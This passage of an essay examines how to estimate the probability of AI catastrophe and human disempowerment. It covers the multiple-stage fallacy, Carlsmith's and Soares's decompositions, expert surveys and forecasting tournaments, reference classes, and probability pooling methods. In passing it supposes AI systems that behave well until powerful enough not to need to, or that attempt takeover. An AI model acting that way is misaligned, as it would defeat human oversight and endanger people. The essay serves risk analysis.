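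Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters list many stages, give each a middling probability, and arrive at a tiny number for something that may well happen. They tend not to imagine fully what it would mean for the earlier stages to have come true, and they overlook other ways of reaching the end. (Trump won enough delegates that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place.)

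A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the chance of the second step to 68%. If the first five steps have happened, the chance of the sixth is almost 80%. The chance that all six happen is therefore 13%, more than eight times the 1.6% estimate.

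Soares suspects that Carlsmith's estimate is mostly a product of this fallacy. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so n steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares gives 77% for a three-step version of the argument. When he went quickly through all six steps, he got only 69%, and he takes the gap as a sign that he is prone to the fallacy too.

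An estimate between 1.6% and 12.5% is weak evidence against Carlsmith, because many honest estimates would fall in that range. His three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, well below the 12.5% expected from the fallacy. However, he tried to keep his versions consistent with each other, so their agreement is only weak evidence in his favor.

The better question is how much the steps depend on each other. Carlsmith thinks some are nearly independent. For instance, how hard it is to align an AI system has little to do with how soon anyone can build one. He finds it more plausible that evidence about some steps bears on others. If Yudkowsky turns out to be right about the early steps, people should trust him more about the later ones. Carlsmith also has some sympathy for Soares's view that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill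 everyone. Raising the probability of the fifth step from 40% to 60% for this reason would bring the total to 7.7%.

An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments, so a forecaster who judges the fifth step by how governments treat AI today may overestimate its probability. Carlsmith imagines a rogue system that kills 50 million people before anyone contains it, and expects governments to respond with research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares expects civilization to waste any such warning. He cites the coronavirus, a $10 trillion warning about pandemics that he didn't think would stop even gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Poor conditioning usually makes a chain's result too low, but Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which way to adjust this step.

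### Vivid detail and loose definitions

People sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. A chain of steps can encourage a similar mistake, because readers who can picture how each step leads to the next may think each one more likely than the evidence warrants. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go." If each of his first five probabilities should be a tenth lower (58.5% instead of 65%, for example), the total falls from 5.1% to 3%.

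The conjunction fallacy pushes the estimate in the opposite direction from the multiple-stage fallacy, and guarding against one can make the other worse. Arbital warns that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a long chain with a tiny final probability more persuasive.

If a term changes meaning between steps, the estimate can come out too high or too low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone builds highly capable AI agents, and in half of those cases the agents also understand how power works. Only the cases with such agents are dangerous, and 20% of them end in catastrophe. The risk is then 45% × 20%, or 9%. A forecaster who uses the broad meaning at the first step and the narrow one at the second will multiply 90% by 20% and get 18%, double the correct figure. Reversing the two meanings gives half the correct figure, 4.5%, because the forecaster multiplies 45%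 by the 10% of all cases with highly capable agents that end in catastrophe.

In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares answered with his own, broader idea of dangerous AI in mind, and noticed that this might have moved some of their disagreement from one step to another. Carlsmith admits that his steps are too vague for a prediction market, but points out that definitions can also be too precise, because narrower ones exclude some of the futures people worry about.

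### What a careful forecaster can do

Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. Jeff Kaufman defends it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), written after Yudkowsky used one of his posts as a bad example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will one day live again. He says he did condition each step on the earlier ones. For example, he gave a low probability to a simulated brain costing too much to run, which might otherwise seem likely, because computers would probably be cheap by the time technology could scan a brain.

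Kaufman also looks for answers that contradict each other. If someone gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China, either they think any war would be with both, or they should put the chance of war above 50%. His first attempt at the cryonics estimate failed a check of this kind, because it had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

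As evidence that the method works, Kaufman mentions that businesses use it to predict how many people will get through each stage on the way to a sale, and he finds that it does much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many customers pass each stage, since those who reach a later stage have by definition passed the earlier ones. There are no such counts for how often trillion-dollar AI disasters lead to human disempowerment. The business example supports the multiplication, which nobody disputes, but it is little evidence of whether people can judge conditional probabilities for events that have never happened.

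Using fewer steps gives a forecaster fewer chances to go wrong. If they split a step with a probability of 40% into two equally likely steps, each should get about 63%. If they say 50% for both out of caution, the 40% becomes 25%. But merging steps can hide how much has to happen. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who gave this 5% as a single event would get a lower, more accurate estimate by splitting it into steps.

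He suggests that when several steps share a cause, that cause should be made a step too. Silver could have estimated how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, and then Trump's chances with and without that skill. In the AI example, this means first asking whether AI is hard or easy to control. The chance of all six steps happening is 26% if it is hard and almost zero if it is easy, and averaging the two gives the correct 13%.

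### Which side needs everything to go right

Carlsmith also rewrote his argument as a list of six ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of safety. Soares doesn't accept this as a check. Any one of the six is enough for safety, so giving each a 50% chance produces a 98.4% chance of safety. This is just 100% minus the 1.6% chance of catastrophe that the original chain produces when each of its six steps is given 50%.

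Soares wants forecasters to compare a chain in which catastrophe requires every step with one in which *survival* requires every step. As an illustration, he supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the risk is 77.5%.

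Carlsmith finds the example helpful but doubts that survival needs all three conditions. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity survives whenever all three hold, and also in 40% of the cases where at least one fails, the chance of survival rises to 53.5%. Soares's chain is too pessimistic because it leaves out some ways to survive, while Carlsmith's own chain leaves out some ways to fail and so is too optimistic.

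Karnofsky describes some of these ways in *Success without dignity*. In his earlier stories of how AI might go well, a leading AI company and a body that sets and monitors standards both had to make many good choices. He now argues, against Yudkowsky, that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem stops growing in size and influence. He claims that survival doesn't depend on everything going right, but not that muddling through is likely to work. If there were three independent ways to muddle through, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 66%.

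The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build their estimate from four ways in which humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wanted to. Multiplying the probability that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, gives the risk:

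| Chance that each way works, if the earlier ones fail | Risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it takes a lot of confidence to put the risk below 5%. Someone who gives 80% to the first two ways together must give at least 75% to the other two. (Their paper also contains a small slip. For a pessimist who gives each way between 5% and 25%, it puts the lower end of the risk at 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.)

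This method starts from survival, but disaster still requires every way of surviving to fail, so it isn't the comparison Soares asked for. Middling probabilities lower the estimated risk, as they do in Carlsmith's chain, and adding a fifth way with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%.

Leaving a way to survive off the list makes the risk look higher than it is, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound and Carlsmith's kind of estimate as a lower bound. Adding an entry for all other ways to survive wouldn't help, because it would be another catch-all. Dung recommends using both methods to get a range. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

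The suggestion is good, but the bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed steps are right. Someone who answers 50% at each of the four stages would get an upper bound of 6.25% for the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's later estimate is above 10% by 2070. The two figures don't quite contradict each other because they concern different events. Cappelen and colleagues don't count futures in which AI systems rule but leave people free to run their own lives.

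Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticizes "linear" models of this sort. He argues, in part, that a person with no opinion about any of the safety layers should put the risk higher than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to each other. The hard and easy worlds show one way this could happen. If the two worlds are equally likely, and each of four layers fails with probability 80% in the hard world and 20% in the easy one, then each layer has a 50% chance of failing. But all four fail together 21% of the time, rather than the 6.25% expected if their failures were independent.

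Grossi adds that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate. State-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possible futures is complete, and option uncertainty is doubt about what an action would cause. A government that bans AI research, for instance, can't be sure whether the ban will stop the research or drive it into secret laboratories. Either kind can make the estimate too high or too low. An incomplete list, for example, may leave out disasters or ways to prevent them.

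### Mistakes in a rocket

Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, argues that correcting his mistakes wouldn't lower his estimate much. He accepts that he must be wrong about something, but says that when people build a rocket for the first time, a mistake doesn't usually make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. In terms of the mixture, he is claiming that f is about as high as m, even when m is close to 100%.

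The rocket analogy works for mistakes by AI developers. A rocket flies only if many parts work together, so a random error almost always makes it worse. If the developers' safety plan relies on ten assumptions and one is false, the plan will probably fail.

Yudkowsky's model, however, is a forecast that the rocket will crash, and that forecast can be wrong because someone else does good work. An engineer might predict that the heat of re-entry will destroy any spacecraft, without foreseeing that someone will invent better heat-resistant tiles. Defenders of the analogy answer that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident, and that makers of light bulbs took decades to settle on tungsten. But the inventor of the tiles solves the problem deliberately, even though the forecaster didn't expect it.

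Much then depends on whether AI developers can learn from failures, as rocket engineers do by watching rockets explode. Carlsmith expects them to learn from limited deployments, and thinks it misleading to imagine someone pressing a single red button after gathering almost no data. The rocket analogy is much stronger if the first serious failure is also the last, or if systems behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. The analogy can also count against catastrophe, because an AI system that tried to take over the world would be attempting something difficult for the first time, and mistakes in its plan would rarely help it.

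Even a strong version of the argument affects high and low estimates very differently. Suppose q is 30% and f is 80%, because most flaws leave the danger in place. An estimate of 95% falls to 90.5%, while Carlsmith's 5.1% rises to 28%. With q at 30%, the correction can raise the 95% estimate by at most 1.5 percentage points, even if catastrophe is certain whenever the chain of steps is flawed.

### Averaging over the flaws

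Each of these flaws has its own direction, but a reader who thinks the chain may be flawed doesn't know which flaw it has. The fallback is therefore an average over the possibilities. Sort the ways the chain could fail by their main flaw, and let wᵢ be the probability of flaw i given that there is one. Let fᵢ be the probability of catastrophe given that flaw. Then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The table gives invented figures for two readers of Carlsmith's argument who agree about how much each flaw would matter but disagree about which flaws are likely. In the last row the chain is worthless, so the reader is left with p, their belief before the argument.

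| Main flaw | Risk given this flaw | Weight for reader A | Weight for reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing routes | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Missing obstacles | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Steps judged in isolation | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Vivid detail | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| Loose definitions | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Worthless chain | p | 20% | 20% |

For reader A, who worries most about missing obstacles and steps judged in isolation, f is 6.15% + 0.2p. This exceeds 5.1% for any p, so the correction raises the estimate. For reader B, who thinks Carlsmith probably overlooked obstacles or found his own story too convincing, f is 3.3% + 0.2p. With p at 1% and q at 30%, reader A ends up at 5.5% and reader B at 4.6%.

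Reader A gives the two flaws that exaggerate the risk (missing obstacles and vivid detail) the same total weight as the two that understate it (missing routes and steps judged in isolation). The estimate still goes up, because 5.1% can be too high by at most 5.1 percentage points but too low by far more. If it is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, the average is 8.6%. Low estimates therefore tend to rise somewhat, though good reasons to expect exaggeration can outweigh this. One such reason is that, as Carlsmith admits, most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI.

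For reader B, the correction raises the estimate if p is above about 9% and lowers it if p is below that. None of Carlsmith's six steps can be used to estimate p.

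## Evidence for a fallback estimate of AI catastrophe

People have used surveys, forecasting tournaments, past events and market prices to estimate p, the probability of catastrophe a reader would assign without Carlsmith's chain. A usable figure must cover the same catastrophe, by the same date, as the chain, and must still hold if the chain is wrong. Most published figures don't meet both conditions.

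### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey with published results, conducted in October 2023. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it will soon publish results from a 2024 round. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Of the respondents, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

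The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 16%, as the fallback, because it gives every answer equal weight. Someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless will prefer the median, 5%.

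The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Another 661 respondents answered a narrower question about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, but the median rose to 10%. Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was 9%. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist, and the question covered a wider range of disasters, so the mean should have been above 16.2%. Having to divide 100% among five options probably lowered it.

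The 5% estimate has no deadline, while Carlsmith's covers only a catastrophe by 2070. This may not matter much, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years from the same year's survey. A bigger difference is that the survey question covers every way AI might cause the disaster, including people using it as a weapon.

The estimate depends most on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question, before the start of an event about AI and existential risk that they had chosen to attend. Grace and colleagues hid the subject of their survey from the people they invited as far as they could, paid those who took part, and found no sign of a large bias in who responded. But they found that researchers who had thought more about AI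 risk gave higher probabilities. Thinking about the risk may make people see how serious it is, or people who already find it serious may spend more time thinking about it.

### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments on world events. They spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. The superforecasters ended with a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general.

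There were few AI experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median is 0.49% to 10%. People who quote the tournament also tend to leave out the gap between the groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as near 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

The institute then brought together 22 people from the two ends of this disagreement. Lohn gives the estimates as 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group, though the study's own summary gives 0.12% and 20% for a catastrophe by 2100. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were experts in the field, so a reader who picks a fallback from this study is mostly choosing which group to trust.

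The newest figures come from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, which it questioned in May and June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the catastrophe is one in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

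| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reader who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and uses the figures for slow progress otherwise, gets 4% by 2100. But this estimate is for a different event from Carlsmith's. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest in charge, and AI systems could take power without killing anyone, so the 4% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk he describes.

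Looser definitions of catastrophe give much higher estimates. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. According to the University of Queensland (2026), experts in another study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

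*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that humanity goes extinct, or nearly so, by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, but this is a poor incentive for forecasting extinction, because no one would be left to penalize forecasts that were too low.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI progress

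*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about language models' scores on three tests and an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

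On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but rapid AI progress decided all of them, so they are closer to a single observation.

A reader who uses the superforecasters' 0.38% as a fallback should raise it somewhat, because these forecasters seem to have expected slower progress than there has been. The panel's risk estimate was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which suggests a rough limit on the increase. Even a forecaster who had been certain of slow progress and is now certain of rapid progress would go from 0.38% to about 1.9%, still below the AI experts' median of 3%.

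Participants' accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risk, and superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all 38 questions. The results so far give no good reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most median forecasts for 2025 were fairly close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The exception was a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, whereas a fallback estimate for AI catastrophe has to cover decades.

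### Reference classes

Another approach is to count how often something similar has happened. A simple way to turn a count into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in s out of n past cases, the rule gives the next case a probability of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Without them, a record of no disasters would imply that a disaster was impossible. Here is the rule applied to Alexander's two comparisons, along with the record of human survival:

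| Reference class | Record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | No extinctions in about 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Major inventions | No extinctions in about 100 | 1% |
| Arrival of a more intelligent human species | About 12 replacements in 12 | 93% |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 3,000, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which class AI belongs to. Each estimate has a clear weakness. Almost all of the 3,000 centuries passed before anyone could build a machine, and people could count them only because humanity had survived. Most of the inventions couldn't act without a person using them. The displaced human species didn't design or test their successors, and their replacement could take thousands of years, so the 93% is not a probability of catastrophe by 2070.

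Every prediction of the end of the world has been wrong so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Predictions of famine or war are a fairer reference class, since people survive to record both the correct and the incorrect ones. However, someone would have to decide which predictions were serious enough to include, and that choice could easily determine the estimate.

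The record of long-range technology forecasts has a different limitation. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in a 2016 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this reflects real progress or an old habit of expecting such AI in 15 to 25 years. A long record of bad forecasts would be a good reason to raise q, but it would help little in estimating f, because a forecast can be wrong when the technology arrives late, arrives early, or does something nobody expected.

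A recent case shows how a reasonable reference class can fail. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. In August and September 2025, the institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, at 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Many of the more doubtful panellists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution by the end of 2030 is about 19%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, thought even this rate too generous, since the problems were about a century old on average. (He still said 40%, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had hinted at a solution.)

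OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. The panel's question is still open because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Some panellists had given low numbers for that reason. Panellists who relied on the historical rate were counting problems that only people had worked on. The hundred harmless inventions could mislead in the same way if AI differs from them in a way that affects the risk of catastrophe.

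A reader can give each class a weight instead of choosing one. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies and events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. Suppose the risk is 93% if AI ranks with the rise of humans and 1% otherwise. The average risk is then about 11%. If the risk in the first case is only 10%, because people can design and test AI before relying on it, the average falls to 2%.

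The panel was judging importance rather than danger, and AI could matter as much as the rise of humans while staying under human control. But the calculation shows which inputs people would have to dispute to reach a different fallback. For the fallback to be much under 1%, the weight on the human precedent would have to be far below 11%, or the precedent nearly irrelevant. Taking the precedent at face value gives a fallback of around 11%, so a much higher fallback would require a much higher weight.

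### Interest rates and other chains

Some people look to financial markets for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's stated opinion. If investors expected a catastrophe soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Investors do not seem to expect one. But a 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.1% per year, which would raise interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Changes in inflation or government borrowing would easily hide an increase that small. Low rates are evidence against a widespread belief that catastrophe is near and likely, but they give little help in choosing between a fallback of 0.1% and one of 10%.

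A second decomposition can be a fallback for some flaws in the first but not for others. Carlsmith may have left out some routes to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this flaw because they list ways to survive, which can be done without naming the routes. Their estimate doesn't help if the flaw is that Carlsmith judged each step in isolation, because someone could judge the ways to survive in isolation just as easily.

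### Counting the same argument twice

All the surveys and tournaments asked people for their overall probability of catastrophe. For respondents who know the arguments for AI risk, that figure already includes the arguments and any doubts about them. If s is such a respondent's answer, solving the mixture for the fallback gives

f = [s − (1 − q)m] / q

Suppose a superforecaster who estimates the risk at 0.38% gives Carlsmith's argument a 5% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The argument then accounts for 0.25 of the 0.38 percentage points, and the fallback is about 0.14%. Suppose also that a member of the concerned group who estimates the risk at 25% is 80% confident that the argument is sound and would put the risk at 30% if it is. This person's fallback is 5%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of 66, but their fallbacks by a factor of only 37.

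The beliefs behind these answers are invented, and a small change in them can greatly change the result for the concerned forecaster. If this person put the risk at 31% instead of 30% assuming the argument is right, and kept the same overall estimate, their fallback would drop from 5% to 1%. The more someone trusts an argument, the less we can infer from their overall estimate about what they would think without it. None of these surveys and tournaments collected fallback estimates.

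Respondents who have never encountered the argument give answers that are more independent of Carlsmith's chain, which makes those answers better candidates for p. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. But an expert who hasn't thought about a subject may just be giving a number that sounds reasonable. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

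Published estimates also influence one another. The tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, and four of them gave exactly 5%. Kauk put the main survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers or forecasters, so treating the models' agreement as new evidence would probably count the human estimates twice.

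### Between 0.1% and 10%

One reason for a low fallback is that the catastrophe is so specific. Almost all of humanity has to lose power permanently by a set date, and nothing like this has happened in recorded history. Without a sound argument for expecting it, it is only one of countless ways the century could go. People would also resist, and some of the institute's panellists expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the population. The superforecasters heard the other side's best arguments over several months and still estimated the risk at 0.38%. If those arguments raised their estimate at all, it would have been even lower without them.

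The case for a high fallback is that the danger doesn't depend on Carlsmith's six steps. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, which can be worrying even without a theory of how it would go wrong. The closest precedent ended badly for the less intelligent species. Researchers with little exposure to the arguments still give catastrophe a median probability of 5%, and the forecasters with the lowest estimates were also the most surprised by how fast AI improved. AI could also lead to disaster in more unforeseen ways than any earlier technology, since it could find some of them itself.

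Neither case is decisive, but together they rule out very low and very high fallbacks. A fallback well below 0.1% would require positive evidence that AI is safe, and the failure of an argument for danger isn't such evidence. Even the sceptics chosen for the institute's second study didn't go below 0.1%. Support for a fallback above 10% comes mostly from people who already accept the arguments in question, or from treating the displaced human species as the only relevant precedent. The survey mean of 16.2% is an exception, but it has no deadline, includes deliberate misuse and depends heavily on a minority of very high answers. For the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, a range from about 0.1% to 10% seems defensible. The ends of that range are a matter of judgement, and a reader could reasonably move either by a factor of two.

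The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, which matters most to someone who thinks any flaw would make the chain worthless. Readers A and B gave that case a weight of only 20%, so they can estimate f more precisely. With p in this range, f runs from about 6.2% to 8.2% for reader A and from about 3.3% to 5.3% for reader B. Reader A therefore still adjusts Carlsmith's 5.1% upward, and reader B adjusts it downward unless p is close to the top of the range.

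## The mixture applied to published AI risk estimates

Published estimates of AI risk vary so much that the same correction can raise one and lower another. The table applies the mixture to three of them: 5% is Carlsmith's six-step figure, 0.38% is the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament, and 95% represents arguments that catastrophe is almost certain. Fallbacks of 20% and 50% are above the 0.1% to 10% range that the evidence supports, but some readers hold them.

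| Model estimate (m) | Fallback (f) | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.1% to 10% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 3.5% to 6.5% | 2.1% to 8% |
| 5% | Unknown | 4.5% to 14.5% | 3.5% to 33.5% | 2% to 62% |
| 0.38% | 5% | 0.84% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 50% |

For Carlsmith's 5%, the fallback f matters most when its value is very uncertain. With q at 30%, raising f from 1% to 50% adds 14.7 percentage points to the mixture, while raising m from 1% to 10%, the range of Carlsmith's own estimates, adds 6.3. With f at 20%, raising q from 10% to 60% adds 7.5 points. But for someone who accepts a range of 0.1% to 10% for f, varying f changes the result by only about 3 points, so m matters most. More work on Carlsmith's steps would then be more useful than more work on the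 fallback.

For the 0.38% estimate, the model's figure m hardly matters. Halving it lowers the mixture only from 1.8% to 1.6%, while doubling either q, the probability that the model is wrong, or f, the fallback estimate, nearly doubles the result. Of these two, f matters more because it is uncertain by a factor of 100 and q by much less. For the 95% estimate, q matters most. Each ten-point increase in q lowers the mixture by 7.5 points, while raising f from 0.1% to 10% changes it by only 3 points.

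The 0.38% row applies only to a reader who gets a figure like this from an argument. Carlsmith's six-step argument, for example, gives 0.41% if the reader assigns 40% to each step. The superforecasters' 0.38% is an overall belief that already includes their doubts, so applying the mixture to it would count those doubts twice.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

The mixture is an ordinary weighted average of two probabilities. Forecasters often average the log-odds instead and convert the result back into a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the ordinary average linear pooling and the log-odds method logarithmic pooling.

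With m = 5%, f = 20% and q = 30%, the ordinary weighted average is 9.5%. The log-odds are −2.94 for 5% and −1.39 for 20%, and their weighted average is −2.48, which converts back to 7.7%.

That difference is small but grows as the two estimates move apart. For the one-in-a-billion report, with q and f both at one in a thousand, the mixture came to one in a million. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 1.014 in a billion, so the fallback barely changes the report's estimate. If the report had put the risk at zero, averaging the log-odds would also give zero for any f below 100%.

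The formula requires the ordinary average because the argument is either sound or flawed. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends ordinary averaging on the same grounds for a reader who has asked two experts and believes that one of them is right but doesn't know which. If the experts say 1% and 10%, the reader should settle on 5.5%, whereas averaging the log odds would give 3.2%.

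The post also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that do not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

Log-odds do better when several people have each seen part of the evidence and give their overall judgement. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains why. By Bayes' theorem, someone who learns E should update as follows:

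log-odds of X after E = log-odds of X before E + log[P(E | X) / P(E | not X)]

The last term measures how strongly E supports X. Evidence adds up on this scale, so averaging people's log-odds amounts to averaging the strength of their evidence.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate the difference with a coin that may be biased. Two people start with no opinion about the bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. The ordinary average of their beliefs has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, although 100 heads in 200 tosses suggests a fair coin. Geometric pooling, which extends the log-odds method to more than two possibilities, gives a single peak at 50%, but with only the confidence that 100 tosses would justify.

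Two peaks are a mistake in the coin example because both people tossed the same coin and both samples count as evidence. The mixture, however, should have two peaks. If an argument for safety is either sound, with a risk near zero, or flawed, with a risk of 20%, it would be wrong to conclude that the risk is probably somewhere in between.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which log-odds averages of people's forecasts perform very well on real data, and recommends choosing the method to fit the context. A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same events but stop watching at different times. The experts who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a method that gives extreme answers more influence did better.

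According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), ordinary averaging gives different answers depending on whether people update on new evidence before or after they combine their beliefs. Logarithmic pooling avoids this, but its answers depend on whether the probabilities of separate outcomes are added before or after pooling. No formula can avoid both problems. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that ordinary averaging may be a fair procedure for a group but is not justified as a way of finding the truth.

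These criticisms apply to merging different people's opinions with fixed weights, whereas the mixture combines one person's estimates with weights that change with the evidence. Suppose an early accident has a 1% chance if the argument for safety is sound and a 10% chance if it is flawed. If the accident happens, Bayes' theorem raises q from 30% to 81%. A reader who updates q along with m and f gets the same answer whether they mix the estimates before or after updating.

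Using both methods can make sense. If several reviewers have judged the same chain of steps, a reader can average the log-odds of their results to get m, then take an ordinary weighted average of m and f.

### The MTAIR model

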